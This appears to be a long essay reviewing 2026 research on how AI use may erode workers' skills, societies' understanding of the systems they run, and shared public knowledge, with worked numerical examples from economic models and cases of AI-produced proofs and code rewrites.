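When β is below 1, the AI replaces more of the worker's judgement than it draws on, and the feedback reverses. Caosun and Aral give an example with full skill at 5, α at 2.5, β at 0.3, γ at 1 and κ at 0.1. The immediate effect on output of handing over the first bit of work is α + (β − 1)S, where S is the worker's skill. This is +2.5 for a complete novice and 2.5 − 3.5, or −1, for an expert. Because the AI would lower her output, the expert doesn't use it and keeps her skill. The novice hands over everything and produces 1.5 a year indefinitely, but would eventually have produced 5 a year through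 practice. In their model, workers who start with a skill below about 1.67 fall to zero, and those who start above it rise to 5.

They give this example a discount rate of 0.1, and at that rate it doesn't work for a complete novice. One who practises without AI from the start has a total discounted output of 25, against 15 for one who automates everything, so a patient decision-maker would have the novice practise. At the manager's rate of 0.33 full automation does come out ahead, at about 4.5 to 3.5. (The example is from the paper's first version, which has since changed, according to Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*.)

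The correction makes impatience more important to the argument. Caosun and Aral also show that a small difference in the decision-maker's discount rate can determine whether a worker near the dividing line becomes an expert or never learns. A firm under pressure for quick results is therefore the most likely to let its juniors go without learning, particularly in work that takes a decade to learn.

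### Better AI and lower output

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models workers who choose how much effort to put in. Effort, skill and AI assistance all contribute to output, and workers stop adding effort when more is no longer worth the trouble. If skill is fixed and the AI always works, more AI never lowers output. When at least one of those conditions fails, the paper finds two ways that more AI can lower output.

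One way output can rise while skill falls is through learning, because skill grows with effort and otherwise fades. In a hypothetical firm, half the staff are experts who produce 1.5 units each and half are novices who produce 1.0, so the average is 1.25. With AI, experts produce 2.0, while novices still produce 1.0 but no longer have to try. At each skill level, people produce at least as much as before. But novices who don't try seldom become experts, and after some years only one person in eleven is an expert and the average has fallen to 1.09. If the AI then improves until novices produce 1.5 and experts 2.5, the average rises to 1.59, even with so few experts left.

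Average output can fall even when every group does as well or better, because more people are in the weaker group. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Aouad and colleagues show that with two levels of skill, output can rise, fall and rise again as AI gets better. The fall happens only if skills fade quickly enough and the lost effort reduces learning by more than the AI raises output. Basic skills that people rarely forget are fairly safe.

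The other way involves no loss of skill. Suppose a report is worth 1 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. A writer can make sure it is right, but the effort is worthwhile to her only if it adds more than 0.3 to the report's average value. She has to decide before she knows whether the AI's version is right. If the AI is right 60% of the time, her effort adds 0.4 on average, so she makes it and every report is right. If the AI improves to 80%, her effort adds only 0.2, so she stops and a fifth of the reports are wrong.

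The writer's choice makes sense for her, since she saves effort worth 0.3 and gives up output worth 0.2. It becomes a problem if a wrong report harms other people more than it harms her. A similar fall can occur when an AI's good answers get better but it fails just as often. In the general version, whether this happens depends on how quickly the returns to extra work diminish, and for many kinds of work better AI always helps.

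Caosun and Aral's analyst loses output because of choices made with the future in mind. Aouad and colleagues mostly assume that workers don't look ahead, but they report that the paradoxes also appear when workers do. The result is therefore hard to attribute to one particular assumption about foresight.

### Skill that may not come back

In Caosun and Aral's model nobody loses a skill for good. Someone with none left who gives up AI is halfway back to full skill in 2.3 years. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reach a much darker conclusion by assuming that people need some skill in order to gain more. Their equation for skill, H, is

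dH/dt = a(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − bHD

D is the share of work that people delegate, a is the speed of learning and b is the speed of forgetting. The factor (H + 0.01) nearly stops learning when skill, H, is near zero. In a second equation, delegation grows when the AI's ability, K, exceeds people's own skill and when others are delegating too. As people lose skill, they have more reason to delegate, so they practise less and lose more skill.

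Park and colleagues simulated groups of 100 people with AI of varying ability, K, where 1 is the level of a human expert. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and under 0.05 at 0.95. They put the threshold for this drop at about 0.85, though it moved between roughly 0.82 and 0.92 under other settings.

Park and colleagues estimated K for real systems by dividing AI scores on professional tests by human experts' scores. This gave 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 two years later, and current models are far stronger. If both the threshold and this way of measuring K were right, skills should have been collapsing for more than three years wherever people use AI heavily. The experiments have found nothing so drastic, though they are too short to rule it out. Park and colleagues accept that test scores overstate what AI can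 do in real work, and they describe the threshold as a hypothesis that follows from their equations.

The model's main comparison with data uses mathematics scores from the international PISA tests in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The model accounts for about 95% of the variation in scores, but much of that variation is probably just the lasting gap between countries, since some score far above others in every round. Nearly all of the period came before generative AI, and schools changed in many other ways over those two decades.

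The claim of irreversibility depends heavily on the learning rate, a. Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated for a decade "would require centuries of sustained AI-free practice" to recover. By their equation, people who start from zero and do all the work themselves get halfway back after about 4.6/a years. That is about 350 years with the rate they fitted to the school scores, 0.013, read as a yearly rate, and about 15 years with Caosun and Aral's rate of 0.3. Fifteen years is far longer than 2.3 years and would be a disaster for a hospital, but the loss wouldn't be permanent.

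People can also get stuck using AI even if they could relearn every skill they lost. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, modelled workers who tend to copy colleagues who are doing well. An expert's unaided work is worth 1, so experts as a group take up AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than that. Once everybody uses AI, anyone who tries to work without it starts with almost no skill. Her colleagues are unlikely to copy her while she is doing poorly, and she may return to AI before she has relearned enough to change that. With Lambiotte's usual settings, the group returns to unaided work only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below about 0.32.

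Suppose an AI company cuts its prices and the net value of using AI rises from 0.6 to 1.1. Everyone switches to AI. When prices go back up and the value returns to 0.6, everyone keeps using it, although they would each be producing 1 if they had never started. They go back to working without AI only if the value falls below 0.32. If people relearned twice as fast, that threshold would be about 0.49, so the value wouldn't have to fall as far before they stopped using AI. How fast they lost the skill doesn't affect the threshold.

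The workers in Lambiotte's model base their choices on what their colleagues earn now and never plan ahead. A firm that realized it was stuck might pay for a year's retraining, so lock-in would probably be weaker in practice than in the model. But few workers could afford to retrain on their own.

### What the assumptions leave out

Caosun and Aral hold the quality of AI fixed. The analyst's output takes almost seven years to fall below its old level, and hardly anyone will use the same AI for that long. If α rises past 1.25 in the meantime, her long-run loss of output disappears. Such improvement in AI is probably the best reason to doubt that steady-state loss will be common.

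However, this is a poor reason to stop worrying about skill. In the same example, each 0.1 increase in α raises usage by five percentage points and lowers skill by 5% of its full level. As AI improves, the analyst's position would gradually become like the clerk's, with higher output and much more to lose. Catrinescu extends the model to AI that covers a growing share of a firm's tasks, which raises the question of where the firm's future senior staff would come from. Caosun and Aral add that β may gradually fall as people get used to a tool and stop checking it, so a deployment that starts well can go bad even if nobody changes it.

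The model also includes only one skill, which AI use can only weaken. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that people may gain new skills by using AI. The analyst's long-run shortfall is 0.016, so any new skill worth more than 1.6% of her original output would outweigh it. Park and colleagues tried a version with two skills, in which people put all the time they saved on one into the other. Total skill ended up slightly higher than without AI, but only while the AI was bad at the second skill. When it became good at both, both skills collapsed. The gain therefore lasts only as long as there is some skill that AI does badly.

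Using some tools does not weaken skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. Caosun and Aral say their results don't apply to AI that teaches its users.

Finally, the AI in the model never fails. A simple correction is to assume that the clerk's AI is sometimes unavailable, and that he produces only 0.375 when it is. If lost output were the only harm, the AI would have to be down more than 27% of the time before he produced less on average than he did before AI. So outages are a weak argument against using AI for ordinary office work.

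Firms may still want their workers to stay skilled in case the AI fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models an AI that improves over time but sometimes fails, and a worker has to step in. In the model, a firm whose workers can't leave gives the most practice to the least skilled, who have the most to gain from it. If workers can change jobs and firms all pay about the same, firms also compete by offering work that builds skill. Such work appeals most to workers who are already skilled, and the practice may go to them instead. So the freedom to leave, which ought to protect workers from the augmentation trap, may protect the more skilled much better than the less skilled.

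Singh and colleagues assume that people learn best from AI that mostly works but occasionally fails. In Park and colleagues' simulations, people whose AI was unavailable a quarter of the time kept an average skill of 0.35, compared with 0.13 for people whose AI never failed. An employer could provide the same practice with reliable AI by switching it off when work is slow.

### Data that would test the models

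The models need measurements of unaided skill over years. At Caosun and Aral's learning rate, the analyst would lose less than 1% of her skill in the first three months, far too little for a trial of ordinary size to detect. Caosun and Aral propose that a firm randomly vary how much, or in what way, its workers use AI, then test everyone without AI at the start and every six months. Such a trial would give estimates of κ and of how far skill falls at each level of AI use.

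Taking AI away from some of these workers afterwards would help to tell the models apart. If Caosun and Aral are right, recovery is fastest at first and then slows. If Park and colleagues are right, people who have lost nearly everything improve very slowly at first and faster later. If output had fallen only because workers were making less effort, as in the example of the reports, it should recover almost at once.

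To test the claim about impatient managers, Caosun and Aral suggest a different experiment, in which some managers get bonuses for short-term output and others get bonuses that depend on results over several years. The short-term group should push AI use harder and end up with less skilled staff, but only in jobs where AI's long-run benefit is already doubtful. If both groups used AI in the same way, that would cast serious doubt on the explanation for the trap, whatever happened to the staff's skills.

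*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) points to useful data from studies of how long people retain skills, long-run logs of AI use, and surveys that measure AI use and unaided skill on a common scale. Averages won't be enough, because Lambiotte found that two groups with the same average skill and the same share of AI users can end up at opposite extremes, depending on whether the people still working without AI are the skilled ones.

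Little evidence so far addresses these questions. Caosun and Aral classified nine existing studies, seven of which had enough data to show who gained most from AI. Weaker workers gained most in three of these and stronger workers in two, and a rough score for how much judgement each occupation requires, their stand-in for β, separated the two groups. This result supports their account of what happens when AI arrives, but it doesn't test their claims about skill afterwards.

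## How a society can operate what it does not understand

A worker who loses a skill to AI can usually find somebody else who still has it, but a whole society can't. If nobody anywhere can explain why a drug or a program works, people may still use it safely for years, but they will learn its limits only when it fails.

### Using a result, knowing it and understanding it

In 1950 a patient with a headache could take an aspirin and feel better. Her doctor knew that aspirin relieves pain, because half a century of patients had shown it, but no one yet understood why.

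Understanding here means grasping why something works, well enough to explain it, predict how it will behave when conditions change, and repair it. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) treats understanding as a relation between a system and a target, so anyone who claims there is understanding has to specify who or what understands, and what they understand. Model-based accounts define this relation as having a good enough internal model of the target, while ability-based accounts define it as being able to do certain things, such as answer new questions about the target. The definition used here is closer to the ability-based accounts, which is an advantage because abilities are easier to test than mental models.

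Knowledge passes between people much more easily than understanding does. A doctor can tell a patient in one sentence that aspirin works, and the patient then knows it. To understand why it works, the patient would have to follow some chemistry. So millions of people can know something that only a few of them understand.

### When there is nobody to ask

Individual ignorance of this kind is normal. None of Hardwig's physicists could have explained every number in their own paper. A woman who turns on her tap doesn't know how the waterworks sets the chlorine dose, and the chemist there who does know can't repair the pumps. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, call such a group a community of knowledge. Its members benefit from one another's expertise as long as they can keep track of who knows what, so the woman only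 needs to know whom to call if her water tastes odd.

If nobody understands some part of a waterworks, the staff have no expert to call. They can try things until the water improves, but they can't say beforehand which changes are safe. Nor can they tell whether the plant has run well only because of some condition that is about to end.

A society can end up operating systems it does not understand because it has forgotten how they work. In *Intellectual Debt* (2019), the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain describes how the Royal Bank of Scotland applied a routine software patch in 2012, after which millions of customers couldn't withdraw money or make payments. The problem took days to fix. Zittrain blames technical debt, the complexity that builds up when engineers make quick fixes and put off cleaning up the code. Many banks still run programs in COBOL, a language from the 1960s that most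 universities no longer teach, though a bank in trouble can at least look for a retired programmer who remembers it.

### Intellectual debt

Zittrain uses the term "intellectual debt" for relying on answers that work before anyone can explain why they work. No retired expert can supply the explanation, because nobody has had it yet. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, and he dates the explanation of how it works to 1995, though much of it came earlier. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body making prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and inflammation. Prostaglandins also protect the stomach lining, so his finding helped to explain why aspirin can make the stomach bleed. Understanding how aspirin works gave researchers ideas for better painkillers that trial and error might never have produced.

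Zittrain accepts that such debts are often worth taking on, since only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. He worries that machine learning extends this way of finding answers from pharmacology to almost every field. One problem is that people can't predict how a system will handle unusual cases. He describes how students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that it looked the same to a person, but Google's image classifier labelled it guacamole. The classifier's builders didn't know how it recognised a cat, so they couldn't have listed such errors in advance.

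Intellectual debt compounds when one unexplained system feeds another. Zittrain illustrates this with two simple pricing programs. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers asking about $1.7 million and $2.1 million for the same used biology book. He worked out that the first seller set its price at 99.83% of the second's, while the second set its price at 127.059% of the first's. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27% (0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268), which would take a $100 book past $1.7 million in 41 rounds. Eisen could find the cause because each rule was a single multiplication. If both sellers had used learned models that took in hundreds of signals, he would have seen the same absurd prices but been unable to work out the rules behind them.

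Suppose engineers can find the cause of four out of five strange outputs from any one AI system. If they have to trace a fault through a chain of five such systems, they will succeed only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), assuming that success with one system doesn't affect their odds with the next.

Drug interactions are also hard to predict without knowing how the drugs work. Ten drugs make 45 pairs that might interact badly, and twenty make 190 pairs, or more than a million combinations if larger groups are included. A pharmacologist who understands the drugs can rule out most of these without testing them. Without that knowledge, pharmacologists have to test them or, as Zittrain says usually happens, wait for patients to get ill.

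He proposes that society keep a kind of balance sheet of where it uses unexplained answers, so that researchers can start with the riskiest uses. Companies would have to deposit copies of important data sets and algorithms where academics could study them. Without such a rule, he expects much of the debt to build up inside firms that are satisfied with answers and have no reason to look for a theory.

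### Illusions of understanding

A balance sheet works only if people know what they don't understand. Messeri, an anthropologist, and Crockett, a cognitive scientist, argue that AI may make scientists worse at knowing this. One of the three illusions they describe is the illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that one understands something more deeply than one does. In Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, Messeri explains that people tend to assume they know something when somebody in their community claims to know it. The interviewer mentions research cited in Messeri and Crockett's paper, in which people who could look something up with a search engine came to believe they knew it themselves.

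The illusion of exploratory breadth affects a whole field. Suppose psychologists use language models in place of human volunteers. They can run thousands of studies a week, but only on questions they can put to a language model. If they forget the other questions, they will think they are exploring all of psychology when they are exploring only part of it. The illusion of objectivity is the belief that an AI tool has no point of view, or has every point of view, when in fact it reflects its training data and its developers.

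Crockett compares the result to a farm that grows a single crop, which is efficient until a pest arrives. Messeri and Crockett warn of a phase of science in which "we produce more but understand less". They think fixing AI's factual errors would not remove the danger, because scientists would then trust the tools even more. Neither opposes using AI in science, and Crockett has used machine learning in her own research for years. *Producing more while understanding less with large language models*, a two-page letter in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, took up the phrase in April 2026.

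The 2024 paper is an argument supported by experiments on search engines and on when people trust machines. It doesn't measure what scientists understand. Its slogan could mean that scientists will understand less than they did before, or that they will understand more than before but a smaller share of what they produce. The 2026 work is better evidence for the second meaning than for the first.

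### Proofs without readers

Mathematics is a good test of the warning because a computer can verify a proof that nobody understands. Mathematicians or AI systems write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks every step. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that some came with Lean certificates, but that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. People knew that the conjecture was true well before anyone could explain why. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for many years, but she found the paper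 so badly written that she needed OpenAI's Astra model to piece together its scattered claims.

In November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Reading one line a second for eight hours a day would take 604 days. The proof may be less forbidding than this makes it seem, since formal code spells out many steps that a mathematician would skip.

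People can also understand a proof long before a computer checks it. Number theorists had studied Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for three decades when Claude translated a proof of the theorem into Lean in August 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the translation took about eleven days and left no step unproved. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had £1 million to formalise the theorem over five years, had already put the odds that Wiles was right at 99.9%. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he wrote that the new version follows the early literature on the proof and "adds nothing". He was still impressed, because if AI can do this, it can also formalise new research as it appears.

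### What people added to two AI results

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) is the fullest account of people explaining an AI discovery. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes a number of steps proportional to n² for a list of n numbers, and decades of work had produced only slight improvements. Many researchers assumed that nothing much faster existed, and used that assumption as evidence that other problems were hard. An Anthropic employee then asked Claude to check and improve some cryptographic constructions. Instead, without further human input, Claude found an algorithm that refutes the assumption. The published version takes about n^1.9992 steps.

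For a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent saves less than 2% of the steps (a billion to the power 0.0008 is about 1.017), and Alman and Vassilevska Williams add that the hidden constants are enormous. Nobody will run this algorithm to save time, so nearly all its value lies in what people can learn from it.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams kept Claude's main idea but explained it so that non-specialists could follow. They replaced another part with existing methods for turning one problem into another, which let them show that many other problems, such as comparing tree-shaped data like RNA structures, also have faster algorithms. They extended the idea to refute three more conjectures in certain cases. They also identified problems it doesn't help with, such as finding four numbers that add up to zero. With Claude they had found slightly faster versions, but they left these out because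 they were much more complicated. They had earlier tried a similar approach with different algebra and failed, and they can now identify the features of the older identity that make it work.

Anthropic had the main results certified in Lean only after the paper was complete, so the two researchers' work also checked whether Claude was right. But almost everything they added would have been just as valuable if the certificate had come first, because a certificate wouldn't have connected the algorithm to other problems or shown where it stops working.

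By 14 October there was a simpler proof with weaker exponents, in Karingula and Lovett (2026), *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*. The core task is to compute chosen entries in the product of two tables of numbers. In the smallest case each entry has the form p₁q₁ + p₂q₂, and their proof starts from this identity, in which q₃ is chosen so that q₁ + q₂ + q₃ = 0:

[(x₁ + p₁)(y₁ + q₁) + (x₂ − p₁)y₁] + [(x₁ + p₂)(y₂ + q₂) + (x₂ − p₂)y₂] + [x₁(y₃ + q₃) + x₂y₃] − (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂

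Each square bracket multiplies out to (x₁ + x₂)y + x₁q, plus pq in the first two. The terms in (x₁ + x₂)y cancel against the product at the end. The terms in x₁q add up to zero because the q's do, which leaves only p₁q₁ + p₂q₂.

This takes seven multiplications instead of two. But the x's and y's can be anything, and Karingula and Lovett choose them so that six of the seven products can also be used for other entries. If each shared product is used for k entries, an entry takes 1 + 6/k multiplications on average. With k at 81, the smallest value they use in the main theorem, that is about 1.07 instead of 2. They then repeat the method on larger and larger tables.

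A Lean certificate would establish only that the identity holds, while a reader who follows these steps can also see why it holds and what would break it, such as q's that don't add up to zero. AI also helped with this explanation. A swarm of AI agents looked for simpler arguments, and the two researchers refined the proof with ChatGPT and Codex.

Khanna, Putterman and Song had a similar role in November, when they published a faster way to find the shortest set of links that connects every point in a network. It is the first method to do this in time proportional to the size of the network without using random choices. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas came entirely from AI, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the proof, then simplified and clarified it. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026)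 cited their result the same month, though researchers need to know only that a theorem is true to cite it.

These cases show that people can clear an intellectual debt quickly when they decide to, but keeping up with new results is harder. Anthropic shared the 3SUM algorithm in September and the paper appeared in October, so the work took two experts roughly a month, with Claude's help. At that rate, OpenAI's 372 results would take 744 expert-months, or 62 years of one person's work. A thousand mathematicians could finish in about three weeks if they had the right specialisms and no new results arrived. But new results did arrive, and Aaronson said in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that by 8 November there were too many for him to write about each one.

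### Who can explain the code

Programmers seldom have anything as strong as a Lean certificate. They usually rely on tests, which check only the cases someone thought of. So when AI writes a large program, people can be less sure it is correct than they can with a certified proof, and they may also understand less about why it works.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Jarred Sumner, describes how Claude translated Bun, the tool he created for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into another language, Rust. Claude translated about 535,000 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. To read the original code in that time, the engineer would have had to read about 1.7 lines a second for eight hours a day. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), by Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub used AI to rebuild the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000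 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with a team in support. Reading every line would have meant reading one about every three seconds, all day, which would have left no time to direct the AI.

Bun's engineers can still explain much of the code. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that programmers mainly build a theory in their own heads of how the program relates to the world and why its parts are as they are. A translation leaves much of that theory intact, so the engineers still know what each part is for. They can also compare the new version's behaviour with the old one's. They are less likely to know the reasons for choices that arose only in Rust, such as how a particular piece of code manages memory. They can ask an AI, but unless they kept a record of the original run, it will have to infer a plausible reason from the finished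 code.

Translation is therefore a milder case than design from scratch. If an agent designs a program and nobody studies the design, then in Naur's view no one has ever had a theory of the program. Something like this happened to the engineer who told Newport that features he had built with an agent had twice crashed his company's product.

### The case for not thinking about it

The philosopher and mathematician Alfred North Whitehead would have seen much of this as progress. In *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911) he wrote that "civilization advances by extending the number of important operations" people can perform without thinking about them. He was praising good notation, which lets a child do sums that once required an expert. He compared thinking to cavalry charges, which an army can make only a few times in a battle and should save for decisive moments. On this view, a mathematician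 who relies on a certified theorem without studying its proof saves her effort for problems that need it.

Whitehead argued that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important operations people can perform without thinking. He was surely right about most operations, but someone understood the mathematical notation he praised before others began to use it mechanically. With AI, the mechanical use can come first. He also compared thinking to cavalry charges, which need fresh horses and should be made only at decisive moments. That comparison assumes that the army keeps its horses and has someone who can recognise the decisive moment.

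Optimists can reply that AI makes explanations, as well as answers, easier to get. If Astra can guide an expert through an unreadable paper, and a swarm of agents can find a simpler proof within days, people can ask for an explanation when they need it instead of having to remember every one. Moshkovitz herself could imagine a mathematics that is "heavenly" for people with creative ideas, which AI would check and carry out, and she thought mathematicians had a lot to learn from the strange new proofs.

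An explanation on demand is useful only to someone who can follow it. A clear, fluent account can also produce the illusion of explanatory depth, in which a reader who finds every step convincing may still be unable to answer a question about a slightly different case. Yan and Gašević's standard for learning suggests a simple check: after the reader closes the chat window, someone asks them what would happen if one assumption changed. AI could be an excellent teacher by this standard.

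People may never be able to explain some of the predictions they use. Zittrain mentions the philosopher David Weinberger's suggestion that parts of nature are predictable with enough computing power but too complicated for any theory a person could grasp. If so, a society that insisted on explanations would have to give up good predictions. It would do better to use them, test them often and avoid relying on them in conditions where they haven't been tested.

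### How to measure a fall in understanding

Suppose a society uses 1,000 important systems and results, and somebody understands 900 of them well enough to explain why they work, predict the effect of a change and repair them. AI then adds another 1,000, of which people understand 200. People now understand 1,100 things instead of 900, but only 55% of what they use instead of 90%. Their understanding has grown, but their intellectual debt has grown faster, from 100 things to 900. If they had also lost their grasp of 300 of the original 900, they would understand only 800 things, fewer than before AI.

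The proofs of 2026 fit the first pattern. Nobody understood a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture before October, so nobody has lost that understanding. Software rewrites are more likely to cause losses, because they replace code that some people understood. The employers of the engineers at Bun and GitHub could find out whether those engineers understand the new code less well than the old.

To measure how well a society understands the systems it operates, examiners would start with a fixed, random sample of systems still in use, giving extra weight to those that could do serious harm. Limiting the sample this way would exclude the loss of skills that are no longer needed, such as driving a steam locomotive. The examiners would ask the people responsible for each system to explain it to an outside expert, predict the effect of a specified change, and find a fault planted in a copy of the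 system. They would record how many people passed, because if only one person understands a system, that understanding could be lost when the person leaves. They would repeat the exercise every few years with new faults of similar difficulty.

Counts of papers, theorems or working programs can't replace such a test, because they measure output. Surveys that ask experts how well they understand their field can't replace it either, because experts may overestimate their understanding. In mathematics, a useful supplement would be to track how many certified theorems still lack a proof that a specialist can follow, and for how long. If that number grew, it would mean that understanding was falling further behind what had been proved, though not that anyone had lost what they once knew.

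The examiners should run each test twice, once with AI and once without. If scores fell over time in both versions, people would be losing their understanding of their own systems even with AI's help. If scores fell only without AI, people could still explain and repair what they use, but only while the AI was available and its explanations were right.

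## How expertise and shared knowledge are renewed

If 5% of a profession's experts retire each year and nobody replaces them, half are gone within 14 years. A society therefore keeps a skill only if newcomers keep learning it. People also have to share what they find out, because nobody can rediscover all of a profession's knowledge alone. AI could disrupt both processes even if everyone working today keeps their skills.

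### Private answers and public knowledge

A programmer who tracks down a rare bug gets a working program. If she explains the fix on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, thousands of others may benefit, though she gains little from posting it. If an AI fixes the bug for her, she still gets a working program but has nothing to post.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how individual learning renews shared knowledge. In the model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. When people learn about their own case, they also add a little to general knowledge. Each person's addition is too small to affect their own results, so they ignore it when deciding how much effort to put into learning. AI gives advice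 about the case and, in the basic version of the model, adds nothing to general knowledge.

The model measures knowledge as precision, which is one divided by the variance of the remaining error. Two equations do most of the work:

Y = σ⁻² + λ_I e + τ

1/X_next = 1/(X + λ_G I e) + Σ²

Y is how precisely someone knows their own case. It is the sum of what they already knew (σ⁻²), what their effort e adds, and the AI's accuracy τ. X is the precision of general knowledge, and I is the number of people who pool what they learn. The two λs convert effort into knowledge. Σ² is how fast the world changes, for example through new diseases and new software, which make old knowledge less useful. If Σ² is 0.1, X falls from 2 to 1.67 in a period when nobody makes an effort, and people have to add 0.5 to keep it at 2.

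The table gives long-run results for one set of illustrative numbers. A decision is worth 1 if the person is right about both the general facts and the case, and nothing otherwise. (σ⁻² is 0.5, λ_I is 1, λ_G I is 10, Σ² is 0.1 and effort costs e²/2.)

| AI accuracy (τ) | Effort, compared with no AI | Right about general facts | Right about the case | Right about both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 96% | 63% | 60% |
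| 2 | 21% | 86% | 89% | 76% |
| 4 | 5% | 71% | 97% | 68% |
| 8 | 0.3% | 40% | 99.6% | 40% |

A moderately accurate AI helps people because better advice about the case at hand outweighs the loss of general knowledge, but a very accurate one leaves them worse off than they were without AI. This happens even though each person is right to save effort, given what everyone else is doing. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the MIT centre that published the paper, calls the best level of accuracy a "sweet spot".

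### When the common stock collapses

General knowledge shrinks in this example but doesn't vanish, and it would recover if people stopped using the AI. It would fall into a trap, with no such recovery, only if effort responded very strongly to incentives. Acemoglu and colleagues set the threshold at an elasticity of 4, meaning that a 1% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by about 4%. The table assumes an elasticity of 1.

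The number 4 comes from comparing the effort needed to maintain a small stock of knowledge with the effort people choose to make. If a small stock shrinks to a quarter of its size, the effort needed to maintain it falls to about a sixteenth. The reward for effort varies with the square root of the stock, so it falls by half. With an elasticity of 2, effort falls to a quarter, which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, it falls to a sixty-fourth, which is too little, so knowledge keeps shrinking until none is left.

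When the elasticity is above 4, a society keeps its general knowledge only if the AI is below a critical accuracy and the society starts with enough knowledge. If either condition fails, it loses all that knowledge. The critical accuracy is higher in larger communities, but it rises slowly with size. In a very large community, each tenfold increase in size raises the critical accuracy by only about the same amount.

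Nobody has measured this elasticity for learning. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, call it the pivotal unknown and expect it to be low among doctors and engineers, whose licences and reputations give them other reasons to keep learning. Most estimates of how much working hours respond to wages are below 1, so 4 would be very high, though learning may be easier to skip than work. The trap therefore looks unlikely in most professions. A low elasticity makes the loss reversible, but the loss can still be large, as the table shows for an elasticity of 1.

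In the model's basic equations, the AI stays accurate as human knowledge runs out, but its advice becomes useless because nobody has the general knowledge to apply it. In popular accounts of the model, the advice itself gets worse. Kallel and El Louadi add such a decline, reasoning that AI learns from what people publish, and consider it the most useful prediction to test.

Stack Overflow has provided an early test. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024), which found that questions on the site fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Catrinescu reports that new questions fell from more than 200,000 a month at the site's peak in 2014 to 3,862 in December 2025 and about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before ChatGPT, and programmers may now be sharing solutions where researchers can't see them.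 Meanwhile, AI has become far better at programming, so its advice hasn't declined as predicted in the field where public sharing has fallen most. It could still decline in fields where AI can't learn by running code and seeing whether it works.

### What the model leaves out

The strongest criticism is that AI now produces general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of AlphaFold, whose predicted protein structures any biologist can use. The proofs of 2026 are further examples. Kallel and El Louadi add that AI can make knowledge easier to share, for instance by turning a programmer's rough fix into clear documentation. If these contributions exceed the human effort that AI displaces, shared knowledge grows.

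Acemoglu and colleagues consider a version of their model in which AI adds a fixed amount of knowledge each period. Knowledge then never falls to zero, but more accurate advice still reduces it. They think AI can make real discoveries mainly where a computer can check the answer, as in games and formal proofs. Such checks are possible in much of mathematics but in little of a field like social work. In the model, knowledge also counts as soon as it is public, although a new proof doesn't improve anyone's decisions until someone reads it.

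AI might also help people pool what they already know. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, find that this depends on how the AI is built. In their model, systems trained on local or specialised data reliably improve learning, but replacing them with one global system worsens it in at least one respect. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) examines AI systems that learn from text written by other AI systems, and tests whether they give outdated facts in place of current ones.

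Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is the same age and learns only for private gain. Real societies include older people whose main work is passing on what they know. She compares them to grandmothers, whose contribution, according to some evolutionary theories, explains why humans live long past childbearing age. These people don't teach to solve their own problems, so AI that solves such problems gives them no reason to stop. Even a few of them would keep knowledge from falling to zero.

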